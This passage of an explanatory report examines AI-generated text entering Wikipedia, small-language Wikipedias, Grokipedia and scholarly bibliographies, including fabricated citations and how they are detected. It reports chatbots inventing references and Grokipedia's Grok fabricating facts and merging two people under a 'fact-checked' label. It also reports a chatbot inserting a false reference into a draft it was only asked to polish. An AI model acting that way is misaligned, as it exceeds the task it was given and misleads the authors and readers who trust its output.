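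In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). This added to the pressure for a stricter rule. Lebleu, who proposed the rule that followed, told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could match, even one using a chatbot.

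Editors accepted the new rule on March 20, by 40 votes to 2 according to Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. It prohibits the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, whether in new articles or old ones. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. The rule warns that a model may go further than asked and change the meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports the sentence.
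- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. They must know that language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, remove any fabrications and check the original's sources, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains.

The second exception permits the kind of work that went wrong at OKA if translators do the checks that some OKA translators skipped. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the ban was not strict enough.

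In principle, the ban shortens disputes because volunteers only have to show that a model wrote a passage. Showing that the passage is wrong can take days in a library. But it is hard to prove that a model wrote a single paragraph, since people can write like chatbots and can deny having used one. A user's whole editing history is better evidence. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once the community has determined that a user has a history of AI use, editors may undo a series of that user's contributions without reviewing them. They may also propose deleting pages that the user wrote more or less alone. This will remove some accurate text, which seems acceptable given how long Wiki Education's audit took.

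More recent measures try to stop machine-written text as editors add it. On September 16, 2026, Wikipedia added a filter for citations that appear to come from a chatbot. Eight days later, it switched on a tool that warns users when they paste text containing hidden data from one of the major chatbots. The tool should reach well-meaning newcomers who do not know the rule, but it will not warn anyone who retypes the text or removes the hidden data first.

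### What is known about the effects

The Wikipedia community has not published figures on the effect of these rules across the site, such as the number of machine-written articles before and after the ban or how often their citations fail. The drop among Wiki Education's students began in the fall of 2025, months before the ban. Unlike most new editors, those students also had training, instructors and staff who followed up on every alert.

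How long machine-written articles stay online is no better documented. Some of the articles in Wiki Education's audit had probably been up for two years or more, because the flagged ones dated back to the terms after ChatGPT's release and staff did not review them until the summer of 2025. Fast deletion avoids up to a week of discussion, but only after somebody has noticed the article. A page that hardly anyone reads can go unnoticed for years, as the article on the invented Aboriginal god did for nine.

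## Small-language Wikipedias and Grokipedia

English Wikipedia has many volunteers who can check and challenge chatbot-written text. Most of the more than 300 other language editions have far fewer. Millions of people speak Zulu, but in September 2026 the Zulu edition had 12,732 articles and only 120 active registered users. If someone posts a nonsensical machine translation to a small edition in a language they don't speak, there may be nobody to notice.

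### Why a small Wikipedia matters to a model

Chatbots and translation programs learn a language from whatever text developers can find in it. A language with few speakers online may have little text besides its Wikipedia. Suppose such a language has 10 million words online, 6 million of them in Wikipedia, and half of the Wikipedia text is uncorrected machine translation. If a developer collects all of it, at least 30% of the training text is machine translation. English has so much other text that Wikipedia made up only 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026). If half of that Wikipedia text had been equally bad, the bad text would have made up only 1.5% of the mix.

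Developers of translation models also need pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and Wikipedia articles on the same subject are an obvious source. If an older program wrote one of the articles, the new model learns that program's mistakes as correct translations. People can then use the new model to post more articles. Developers try to filter out bad text, but *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) lists Wikipedia alongside books as an example of high-quality text, so developers may have little reason to suspect Wikipedia's articles.

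### The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers. Over two decades, only one or two of them contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and people who did not speak the language published nearly all of its articles. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. Kenneth Wehr, who teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, was the only active administrator and had to find and delete these texts.

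In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia, citing the risk of harm to the language, the lack of genuine users and an apparently negative attitude toward the project in Greenland. Any remaining content goes to the Incubator, a site where volunteers build test versions of new editions, so Greenlandic speakers could still revive the edition. The closure stops new nonsense but does not remove old articles from the collections developers have already downloaded.

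Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contain machine-translated portions. The figures are not comparable because the volunteers counted whole articles, while the magazine counted any page with a machine-translated passage.

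Bad text in a small edition can also come from people. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written many of the articles in Scots Wikipedia. That took the teenager years, but a translation program can produce an article in seconds.

Machine translation is also common outside Wikipedia. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* found that the more languages a sentence appeared in on the web, the worse its translations were, which suggests that programs had made most of them. In languages with little text online, such translations make up most of the translated text. Much of it seems to start as poor English text that website owners translate into many languages to earn money from advertising. Cleaning up a small Wikipedia would therefore remove only part of the machine translation from a model's training text.

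### Whether the translations have harmed models

These counts measure contamination, and the harm to models is inferred from them. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø who has warned about badly run editions for years, finds it hard to imagine that these editions won't affect AI models. His expectation is reasonable, but no published experiment seems to trace a translation model's mistakes to articles in a small Wikipedia.

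Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one translation model on a language's Wikipedia as it stands and another on a version in which speakers had corrected the machine translations, then test both on new sentences that people had translated. Correcting the articles would be better than deleting them, because a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. The main obstacle is the shortage of speakers to make the corrections, which is also why the articles are bad.

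*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), probably the closest published work, trained small language models on translated web text and found that the translations affected what the models learned. But a model can pick up the style of translated text without becoming less accurate, and for a language with almost no other text, a decent machine translation may be better training material than nothing. The harm presumably depends on how bad the translations are, and in Greenlandic they were often meaningless.

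### Grokipedia and the case for it

Greenlandic Wikipedia had one administrator who could delete nonsense. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an English encyclopedia, on October 27, 2025. The company's language model, Grok, both writes and edits the articles. Grokipedia started with 885,279 articles, according to Fortune (2025), and now has more than six million.

Musk describes Wikipedia as "woke" and as an extension of mainstream media propaganda. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research that gives some support to a milder version of this complaint. That research found Wikipedia neutral overall, but with a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-center ones. A model can also process far more sources than a volunteer, and it can write about subjects that no volunteer has chosen.

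Some critics of Grokipedia also see merit in it. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, is the subject of entries in both encyclopedias. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) writes that his Wikipedia entry has no errors but dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism, and that Grokipedia is good at finding details in obscure corners of the internet. Grokipedia may also have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart went on to get more readers and more human edits.

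### How much comes from Wikipedia

Musk said on a podcast, quoted in a PolitiFact review (Tuquero, 2025), that the team told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research each subject on the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and add context. Wikipedia's license allows such adaptation if the copy gives credit and carries the same license, and many Grokipedia articles state that they are adapted from Wikipedia.

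*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) matches 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia articles on the same subjects. It gives each pair a single similarity score based on words, phrases, meaning and style, and the scores form two separate clusters. In the published version, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, 6,089 pairs (34%) are highly similar and 11,701 (66%) differ much more.

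Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words, compared with 6,280 for Wikipedia's, and had fewer references per word. Most of this difference came from the pairs of articles that diverged. In those pairs, Grokipedia cited news outlets further to the right than Wikipedia did, mainly in articles on history and religion and on literature and art. This shift does not show that Grokipedia's articles are less accurate, and part of it could be a correction if Wikipedia leans somewhat to the left.

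The most-edited pages are not typical of either encyclopedia, however. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), a comparison by the marketing firm Ahrefs, used 100,000 random pairs of pages. Grokipedia's reference sections averaged 68 external links per page and Wikipedia's averaged 40, although Grokipedia's pages were only 13% longer. This is probably because Wikipedia's volunteers have added many references to its most-edited pages and far fewer to the rest.

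Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of much-edited articles, collected in September 2026. They found that Grokipedia relied relatively less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content, advocacy groups and think tanks. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found dozens of Grokipedia citations to sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. These were a tiny share of the total, but a human editor would be unlikely to allow them on English Wikipedia.

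### Errors in Grokipedia's own text

Tuquero found that Grokipedia's problems often began where its text departed from Wikipedia's. Its article on the Canadian singer Feist was copied from Wikipedia, with an added sentence saying that her father died in May 2021. The source cited for that sentence was a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which could not have reported a death in 2021. A program could catch this kind of citation error by comparing the date of the source with the date of the event.

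Other changes removed sources. In a plagiarism checker, Grokipedia's article on "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, but it was missing all 22 of Wikipedia's references. The facts may have been just as true, but readers could no longer check them without going back to Wikipedia. Tuquero chose the examples rather than sampling at random, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. PolitiFact also withdrew one of the errors it had reported, about the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony, because Grokipedia had been right.

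Adair counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia article "Bill Adair (journalist)", or about one every 175 words. At that rate, his 700-word Wikipedia entry would have contained four errors instead of none. Seven of the 32 errors were fabrications, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won. Adair could check the article more thoroughly than most readers could, but one person's biography is a very small sample.

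A second article, "Bill Adair", merged the journalist with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. It described a career in minor league baseball and a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox, followed by a Pulitzer Prize. Many of the facts were true of one Adair or the other, so checking whether each event happened would not have revealed the mistake. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

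### Corrections that stopped for five months

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes through a form. Grok reviews each suggestion, and a log on the article's page shows whether the model approved it. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, according to Tow Center for Digital Journalism data reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Disputes among volunteers take much longer to settle. Grok also proposed changes, and its accounts made 57.8% of the suggestions that DiResta and Robertson examined.

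Grok stopped accepting or rejecting suggested edits after April 24, 2026. DiResta and Robertson looked at 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions in the following three months. To test whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted the plain fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion got no decision either. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stoppage and found no changes to the text of any article. By August, 13,002 suggestions were pending.

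The log was also unreliable. A mass rewrite in March seems to have removed many of the passages that readers had attached suggestions to, and the software then relabeled accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content.

Updates resumed in late September. xAI had not publicly explained the stoppage when DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August. They do not regard the project as inherently flawed and say many of its articles are thorough and well structured. But a false statement about a living person could have stayed up for five months with nobody for that person to appeal to, whereas any volunteer could have removed it from Wikipedia.

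### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Other companies' chatbots began to cite Grokipedia within months of its launch. In January 2026, Hart (2026), in *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, published counts that Ahrefs had made by running millions of prompts:

| Product | Prompts | Answers citing Grokipedia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | 1.9% |
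| Google Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | 0.09% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 0.06% |
| Google AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | 0.0005% |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | 0.00001% |

ChatGPT cited English Wikipedia in 2.9 million of the same answers, or about 21%. Profound, another marketing firm, put Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. An answer can cite several sources, which explains some of the gap between Profound's figure and the 1.9%, but probably not all of it. The firms presumably used different questions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for ordinary users.

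By March, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across AI products, against 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia had about 70 times as many citations, but by Law's estimate it had 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia was evidently used much more by chatbots than by people coming from search engines.

These counts show that chatbots retrieved Grokipedia pages, but not how often the cited pages were wrong or whether the chatbots repeated the errors. The risk is greatest for obscure questions, because few other pages may exist to contradict Grokipedia, and analysts told Hart that chatbots often used it for such questions. Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge said that ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among its first sources, while AI Overviews usually cited it alongside several others. It is not publicly known whether any later model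 has also been trained on Grokipedia.

OpenAI told Hart that ChatGPT aims to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints, filters out links associated with severe harms, and shows its citations so that users can judge the sources. Showing citations is better than hiding them, but a user who follows a link to Grokipedia finds text written by another model and must check the references there. Perplexity said that accuracy was its central advantage but would not discuss the risks of citing AI-generated material. Google declined to comment, Anthropic declined to answer on the record, and xAI did not reply.

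Wikipedia's volunteers have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, partly because its articles may repeat older versions of Wikipedia, which would make the sourcing circular. Search engines may have limited Grokipedia's reach more than the deprecation did. *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (Search Engine Roundtable, April 2026) reported that Grokipedia initially surged in Google's results and then fell sharply, after which its visibility dropped in AI Overviews, AI Mode and finally ChatGPT.

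## Invented references in the scholarly record

An invented reference in a published paper tends to stay there because the paper normally changes only through a formal correction or retraction, whereas a Wikipedia editor can delete a bad citation in seconds. Citation indexes, the databases that track which papers cite which, process the paper's bibliography automatically, and some then create a record for the nonexistent work.

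### How a model puts a false reference together

References are easy to imitate because they have a fixed form. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how a language model fills that form with names, journals and technical terms that are likely to occur together in a field. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, analyze an invented reference that credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments. Schleider has published on that subject, and the other two have published with Schleider. The volume number is plausible for the year, as is the page range for the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, starts like others from the same journal but does not link to anything.

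A dead DOI is a good reason to check a reference further, but it doesn't prove that the reference is invented. Naddaf and Quill report an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were invented, and 45% of those to real publications contained errors, often in the DOI. Conversely, some correct details don't prove that a reference is sound. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue in which every author was wrong.

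Authors can pick up false references without asking a chatbot for literature. In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary whose authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers, which identify medical papers, into formatted references. According to Li and Mei (2026), in *谁的锅？*, most of its dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added a false reference to a draft it was only supposed to polish. Topaz reported checking the citations but missing the false one, which a journal editor caught.

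### From a bibliography to an index

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay explains how an invented work gets a record in a citation index. The index's software collects papers, extracts their references, and tries to match each reference to a work it already has. If there is no match, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open indexes, appear to leave the reference out. Google Scholar may instead create an entry marked "[citation]", which has no abstract or full text but has a citation count that rises as more papers cite the work.

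Other systems can then reuse the entry. Tay describes library software that turns a reference into a catalog page, where a reader can request a copy even if the article doesn't exist. An index that leaves out unmatched references avoids this problem, but if its matching is too loose, it may link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and inflate that paper's citation count.

### An article that Ben Williamson never wrote

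In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher and journal editor, received a submission that cited a 2021 article by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson works on that subject and had published in the journal named, but had never written the article. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for it and finding a second version of the reference, dated 2022, with a different journal and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva have worked together, but they never wrote that article either. Tay found that the Google Scholar entry had 43 citations.

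The origin of the reference is unclear. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, and Tay suggests that a person may have garbled a real reference or merged two before ChatGPT existed. But these papers come from poor-quality sources whose dates may be false. A genuine 2019 paper could not have cited an article dated 2021 or 2022, so either the dates are wrong or there was an earlier version.

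Some of the later citations may not be copies. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* examined 137 papers containing the reference or its variants. It found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases, and many of the others recombined the same real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Models may well have invented some of these independently, because Williamson is such a plausible author for a title with those words. The study also had a chatbot write ten essays on the subject. It invented 9.2% of the references in them, and one exactly matched the most common version of the false article.

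That match could have come from training, from a web search, or from the model generating the same false reference again. Tay doubts that training is responsible, because such references make up a tiny fraction of the training text, but knows of no way to test this. There is better evidence for a web search. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it answered that the article existed and pointed to another journal's web page, which only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a warning posted by the supposed authors and correctly answered that the article was fake, but its answers varied with the prompt.

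### The count of 146,932

One much-cited phantom reference is little evidence of how common such references are. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Three of their four sources are preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. The fourth is PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and they sampled 10% of these.

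| Source | Papers | References | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social sciences and law) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

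Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested only whether a work with the given title exists. Their matching rules are in a separate document, *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Software looked up each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compared it with the 20 most similar titles. It accepted a match if the titles differed by at most three single-character changes, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than 10% of their combined length. This step matched 95.1% of the references.

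GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles and other non-academic sources and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. A reference passed the last step, a Google Scholar search, if the search found the paper itself, a "[citation]" entry with at least three citations, or at least three records that mentioned the title.

Some real references always fail such a test, for instance because a small journal is missing from the indexes, so only the excess over the rate before chatbots counts as invented. If 3 in every 1,000 references failed in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 7 in every 1,000 fail now, the estimate is 4 in every 1,000. In general:

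invented references in a month = references that month × (failure rate that month − failure rate in November 2022).

The actual calculation also adjusts for differences between the journals and other venues cited, so that a shift toward poorly indexed ones does not look like a rise in fabrication. The failure rates were fairly stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. The team estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 by fitting a growth curve to the monthly numbers and projecting the last four months. Nearly two-thirds of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central, whose figure was apparently scaled up from the sample.

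### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that the false references were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few wholly fabricated ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1 points. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. They were also higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that language models are the main cause.

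Less experienced researchers and small teams cited invented works more often. In many fields, the last author listed on a paper is the senior one. On arXiv, last authors on papers that cited invented works had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 they were writing many more papers than before, and their yearly output had largely caught up with the comparison group's.

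Names in invented references were 22% less likely to match a known author than names in real ones. Those that did match belonged to people who were already prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in a matched set of real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in the invented references. The real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors, so models may be shifting credit through valid citations, which far outnumber the invented ones.

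### What the method misses and what it may wrongly count

The figure is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues left out the 18.2% of references that had no title, and their method counts a reference as real if it has a real title but invented authors. To avoid false accusations, they also counted a work as real if it had enough citations on Google Scholar. This rule leaves out the most cited invented works, such as "Education governance and datafication", which has 43 citations.

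The estimate could also be too high in places, because the subtraction assumes that ordinary failures stayed as common as they were in 2022. Authors or paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) may also have invented references without a model. And a model can garble the title of a real work until it no longer matches. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac with a title resembling one of Cabanac's preprints, but with the wrong journal and DOI. The dental paper's authors traced the reference to a chatbot's suggestion, and the journal corrected it to cite the preprint.

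As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source. The share that did not exist broadly agreed with the estimates, so a large overcount is unlikely.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares that study with an audit in the Lancet, led by Topaz, that found far fewer fabricated references. The audit covered about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, fewer than the other study estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Most of the gap probably comes from the methods. The audit checked only the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or PubMed number, out of 125.6 million, and it counted individual references that appeared in none of four databases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the references the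 audit labeled fabricated really were.

The audit is better evidence about particular papers, while the larger estimate gives a better idea of the size of the problem. Both show fabricated references becoming more common. In the audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Review articles, which medical guidelines often draw on, had about 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles.

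### How many moderators and reviewers caught

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the server and do not normally check its bibliography. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected submissions and found that by August 2025 an estimated 2.2% of their references were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderation thus removed some false references along with papers that had other problems, but an estimated 78.8% got through.

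Journals also missed most invented references. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. In PubMed Central, invented references were markedly more common in the least-cited tenth of journals and markedly less common in the most-cited tenth, with no clear trend in between. Leading conferences missed invented references too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

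However, the 85.3% figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it measures how well journals correct the papers they accept rather than how many false references they stop. Joe Shockman, who runs the screening company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Shockman sells the tool, and journals reject bad papers for many reasons, but the two findings are compatible, because journals may stop many false references by rejecting papers but remove hardly any through editing.

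### Automatic checks

Most checking tools work much like the method above. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The software tries the DOI first. If that fails, it searches for the title in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and then in OpenAlex, Scopus and Google Scholar, accepting titles that are at least 90% similar. A language model with web search then looks for any references that are still missing.

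False alarms are the main difficulty because real references far outnumber invented ones. Suppose a tool catches every invented reference and wrongly flags only 1% of real ones. At the PubMed Central rate of 0.27%, it would flag 27 invented references and about 100 real ones in every 10,000. Someone would have to check all of these flags by hand, and nearly four out of five would be wrong.

Naddaf and Quill examined a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. Of the 100 that Grounded AI's tool ranked as most suspicious, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 turned out to be fine, and 13 remained unclear. If 65 in the whole sample is a typical rate, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain such references.

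Checks at submission can work on a large scale. The machine-learning conference ICLR had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 references for its 2026 meeting. The tool flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for human checking. The organizers rejected manuscripts with confirmed invented references but would not say how many. At the *Review of International Political Economy*, co-editor Alison Johnston rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. These figures show that screening keeps false references out, but there seems to be no comparison of papers published before and after a journal introduced it.

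Google Scholar's "[citation]" entries, which are for works found only as citations in other papers, can make reference-checking tools less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references with only this kind of entry has risen steeply since 2024. Some are real works that are not online, but a tool that accepts any Google Scholar entry will also accept invented ones. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are safer for checking references.

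Even a work that exists online may be worthless as a source. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes AI-written papers credited to invented authors on the repository Zenodo, where anyone with a free account can get a DOI. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index these papers, so references to them pass every check that the cited work exists. Fake papers of this kind led one journal article to cite an invented disease.

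### Penalties and removal

arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, as Tay reports. Publishers' rules vary. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with such references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Johnston's journal does not let the authors resubmit. These rules give authors a strong reason to check, and checking a bibliography costs an author far less than it costs an editor. There appear to be no figures yet on whether the arXiv ban has reduced the number of false references.

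Penalties also depend on somebody noticing the fabricated references. In a case described by Retraction Watch, a librarian named Waite was asked to find some recent articles cited in a paper, but found different articles where they should have been in the journals. Waite then searched for the rest of the paper's references and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted.

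False index entries are even harder to remove. Google Scholar corrects a record only after the source website changes, but an invented article has no source website, only the papers that cite it. Removing the entry for "Education governance and datafication" might require dozens of journals to correct their bibliographies. Retracting a citing paper may not help, since retracted papers usually stay online. Users can hide "[citation]" entries in their results, and Tay suggests that Google Scholar could add warnings to them, but there seems to be no public record of Google Scholar systematically removing invented works.

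### Real papers that do not support the claim

A better approach, which Tay describes in some academic search tools, is to prevent the model from writing references at all. Each retrieved passage has an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the reference stored in the database. In Tay's test of 100 references from such tools, invented references were very rare compared with those from chatbots, although some references had small errors copied from the index.

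This design does not prevent failed verification, where the paper exists but does not support the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) describes the CiteTracer framework, which separates the question of whether a source exists from the question of whether it supports the claim. Looking up a title can answer only the first question. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones, as they were in Wiki Education's flagged Wikipedia articles. They say reliable methods for detecting unsupported citations are still in development.

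## A scanning error and an invented disease that chatbots repeated

Nobody knows who or what first produced the reference to "Education governance and datafication", so it is hard to tell how ChatGPT came to repeat it. Two other falsehoods are easier to trace because their origins are known. One is a nonsense phrase from a bad scan, which language models picked up in training. The other is an eye disease that a Swedish research team made up in 2024, which chatbots most likely found by searching the web.

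### Two origins for one phrase

There is no laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy", but the phrase sounds real partly because its words are ordinary scientific terms. Biologists call bacteria vegetative when they are growing rather than dormant as spores, and an electron microscope makes images with electrons instead of light.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. The software that digitized the pages sometimes read across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers,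 had already suggested this explanation for one of them, published in 1959.

The phrase next appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to an unrelated error. In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image surfaces. A correction by the publisher MDPI supports this explanation, since it changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in a paper that contained the phrase.

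Neither error required a language model, and both Iranian papers came out before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. But the phrase became more common in the 2020s, and by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. Snoswell and colleagues wanted to know whether language models had contributed to the increase.

### Testing one model after another

They gave several models passages from the 1950s papers and had each continue the text. GPT-3 consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy". Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, still produced the phrase. In a test of one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and each was 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative.

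GPT-3 could not search the web, so it must have produced the phrase from its parameters. This is good evidence that it learned the phrase in training, though not quite proof by the standard that Zhang and colleagues set. The phrase is only three words long, and nobody drew it at random from a list of candidates, so there is no way to calculate the odds of a model producing it by chance. The passages also came from papers about bacteria and microscopes, and a model might occasionally blend the two subjects without having seen the bad scan, though several models are less likely to do so consistently.

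The date of the contamination is less certain. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the researchers, told Freethink in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that the contrast with older models shows roughly when the phrase entered the training data. But GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more of the rare text in their training data. GPT-2 could have been trained on the phrase without retaining it.

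To find the source, the team compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training data. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has collected since 2008. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) puts its size at more than 9.5 petabytes and calls it one of the most important sources of training data since GPT-3. GPT-2 and BERT were not trained on it. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, as Freethink points out, and developers have disclosed much less about many later models. GPT-3 was also trained on two collections of books that OpenAI never described in detail, and these could be the source instead.

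### Did a model put the phrase into any paper?

Freethink writes that the team seems to have proven Magazinov's theory that a model had learned the phrase from the scan and then written it into new papers. The test supports only the first part of that theory. No saved chat or admission by an author links any of the 22 papers to a language model.

The phrase may have entered the papers in other ways. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, where the one-dot slip can recur when someone translates a manuscript. The phrase could also have been copied. In November 2022, a Russian chemist drew attention to it after finding it in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Nicholas Wise, who also investigates research fraud, matched that paper to a Persian-language Telegram advertisement offering authorship for sale, and sellers of papers tend to reuse text. ChatGPT wasn't released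 until the end of that month, although GPT-3 was already available to people who sought it out.

The test was also well suited to drawing out the phrase, because it gave the models the text around the original error. Someone writing about wastewater would give a chatbot different text to continue, and the model would presumably write "scanning electron microscopy" nearly every time, since that phrase is much more common in scientific papers. Snoswell and colleagues do not report how often models produce the nonsense phrase in ordinary use. It would also help to know whether the phrase has spread among authors with no connection to Persian, since the translation slip could not explain those cases.

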